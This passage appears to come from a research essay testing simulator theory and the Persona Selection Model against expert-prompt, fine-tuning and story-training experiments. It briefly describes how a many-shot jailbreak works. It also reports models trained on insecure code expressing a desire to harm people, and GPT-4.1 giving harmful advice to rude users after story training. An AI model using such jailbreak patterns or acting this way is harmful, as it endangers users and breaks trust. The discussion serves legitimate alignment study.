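Zhang and colleagues also got mixed results when they gave a model a fixed description of an accountable professional, who asks for missing information, admits their limits, questions faulty premises and changes their mind only for good evidence. Scores rose on some tasks, barely changed on others and fell on the rest. The researchers explain this by saying that a persona's value depends on the task, so the effect of a prompt "may be positive, close to zero, or negative". That is probably right, but it means no result on a single task could count against the formula.

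### Reasoning from a null result

If expert prompts don't improve a chat-tuned model, that is only weak evidence that the model isn't simulating characters, because a simulating model whose default character is already competent wouldn't improve either. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose you think it equally likely that the model simulates characters and that it doesn't. Suppose also that a simulating model with a competent default would show no measurable gain in 90% of tests, and a non-simulating model in 95%. After a test with no gain, the probability that the model simulates falls only from 50% to 49%.

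A fall in accuracy under a toddler persona is more informative. If a fall would appear in 80% of tests on a simulating model and 30% of tests on a non-simulating one, then seeing a fall raises the probability of simulation from 50% to 73%. This is still far from certainty, because a non-simulating model might act the part on request.

The same reasoning can make simulator theory too easy to defend. If an expert prompt helps, defenders can say it selected a better author for the model to simulate. If it makes no difference, they can say the model was already simulating that author, and if it hurts, that the prompt selected a worse one. A theory that can explain every outcome gets no support from any of them, so its defenders have to point to other predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

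One such prediction is that the ceiling should be removable. In the worked example, the tuned model's weights on expert, average and careless authors were 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and the expert cue raised its accuracy only from 87% to 90%. Experts are wrong 10% of the time, average authors 40% and careless authors 70%. If the conversation already contains two questions that the assistant answered wrongly, the weights therefore change to about 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17.

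| Conversation so far | Without expert cue | With expert cue | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers | 87% | 90% | 3 points |
| Two wrong answers | 64% | 83% | 19 points |

The speaker version of simulator theory predicts that after a run of mistakes in the prompt, an expert cue helps a chat-tuned model as much as it helped the base model. A network that only copied the pattern of wrong answers would also get worse after the mistakes, so the useful test is whether an expert prompt restores accuracy. If it restored none, that would be strong evidence against the speaker version. Published tests of expert prompts have mostly used a bare question or correctly solved examples, the conditions where the speaker version predicts the least benefit.

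There is already evidence that context can override what tuning taught. In a many-shot jailbreak, an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model then complies with a new one. In Marks and colleagues' explanation, the examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

The best evidence Marks and colleagues have for the theory comes from fine-tuning experiments, not expert prompts. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it could then answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. Some of the same researchers had earlier trained models to write insecure code, and those models then expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code didn't have this wider effect when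 the prompts explicitly requested insecure code. The idea of an implied author explains the difference, because a person who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request probably isn't. Marks and colleagues were explaining results that others had already published, which is easier than predicting them, but it is hard to see how a theory without characters would have linked bird names to the number of states.

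Some confirmed predictions give simulator theories less support. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested a prediction he drew from the Persona Selection Model, that a base model should represent emotion before any chat tuning. He wrote short scenes that suggest grief or rage without naming an emotion, and trained probes on three base models and their tuned versions. In all six models, the probes separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. This confirmed the prediction, but any model that predicts stories well has to detect a character's grief, so we would expect the same result even if the assistant were not a simulated character.

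### Whether the assistant draws on characters from text

The Persona Selection Model implies that an assistant should have something in common with the people described in its base model's training data. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training chat-tuned models to write short stories about human characters and then talking to the models in ordinary chats. In some stories, a helpful person starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of them with this plot, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of chats where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

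The researchers then asked which characters have the most influence. They wrote 4,000 stories about helpful people and 4,000 about dismissive ones, and gave each group a pointless quirk. When told not to do something, one group would start talking about bees and the other about crows. They also swapped the quirks, in case one was easier to learn. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of chats and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' quirk more often. A base model trained on the same stories behaved in much the same way, though the effect was weaker when the researchers mixed in text like ordinary pretraining data.

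The reversal matters for expert prompts because it shows that a chat-tuned model can associate a behaviour with one kind of character and produce it when a prompt calls up that character. If tuning had made every character alike, the system prompt would have changed the tone but not the quirk. However, the researchers added these quirks after chat tuning, so the result can't show whether chat tuning had already removed the link between a character and what that character knows.

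Another experiment's results fit the ceiling explanation, which requires the default speaker to be well educated already. The stories differed only in whether the university named on a helper's mug, sweatshirt or diploma was elite, such as Yale, or not, such as Middle Tennessee State. GPT-4.1 picked up the elite helpers' quirk at a rate of 49.6% and the other helpers' at 21.7%. One possibility the researchers raise is that the assistant resembles well-educated people incidentally, because it is a technical expert on many topics. But a university's prestige is at best a rough sign of accuracy, and the researchers didn't test whether the assistant's answers were correct.

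The characters' opinions also spread to GPT-4.1. It put future generations first in 54.8% of its answers to open questions when elite characters had argued for that view, in 21.1% when elite characters had argued for helping people alive now, and in 27.5% when universities were assigned at random. On forced choices between charities, though, training on the random version had already moved the model from 16.3% to 69.2% in favour of the future, so the stories had a large effect regardless of who held which view.

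Even if a model's opinions depend on the character it is playing, its factual knowledge may not. To test this, researchers could train a model on text in which helpful characters give one founding date for an invented town and dismissive characters give another, then ask the assistant for the date with and without a system prompt telling it to be dismissive. If the answer changed with the prompt, they could put the model through more reinforcement learning on correct answers and check whether the difference remained.

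The researchers say their results complicate the Persona Selection Model. A story about somebody else is not evidence about who the assistant is, and hardly any character in the original training text has a habit of mentioning bees when told not to do something. The researchers suggest that the network learned to continue in a certain way from a certain internal state, and that a chat with the assistant produces a similar state. This explanation doesn't require a single character behind the replies, but it does require the network to represent a helpful human in a story and a helpful AI in a chat similarly. In early trials, stories about AI characters did not have significantly more influence than stories about people.

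Minder and colleagues offer more direct support for the idea that chat assistants inherit behavior from the base model. The reflections they added to the training documents cited numbered articles of a written constitution. In one test, they left every example that cited a particular article out of the chat tuning. The model that had seen the reflections throughout its original training still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while an ordinary model given the same tuning never cited it.

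Timing mattered too. On moral dilemmas, models that saw the reflections from the start chose the risky option less often than models that saw them only near the end. The difference was about 4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for models with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Minder and colleagues conclude that their results support the Persona Selection Model, and that tuning controls which persona the assistant becomes but can't add values that the base model never learned.

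*Story Imprinting* makes that conclusion look too strong. A few thousand stories were enough to change a finished assistant's moral priorities and, in another experiment, its preference for spreadsheet work, even though the stories conveyed that preference only through body language. A defender could reply that the base model's training data already included people who love spreadsheets, so the stories only selected among characters it had already learned. That reply works for the spreadsheet result and perhaps the sabotage result, but not for the bee result.
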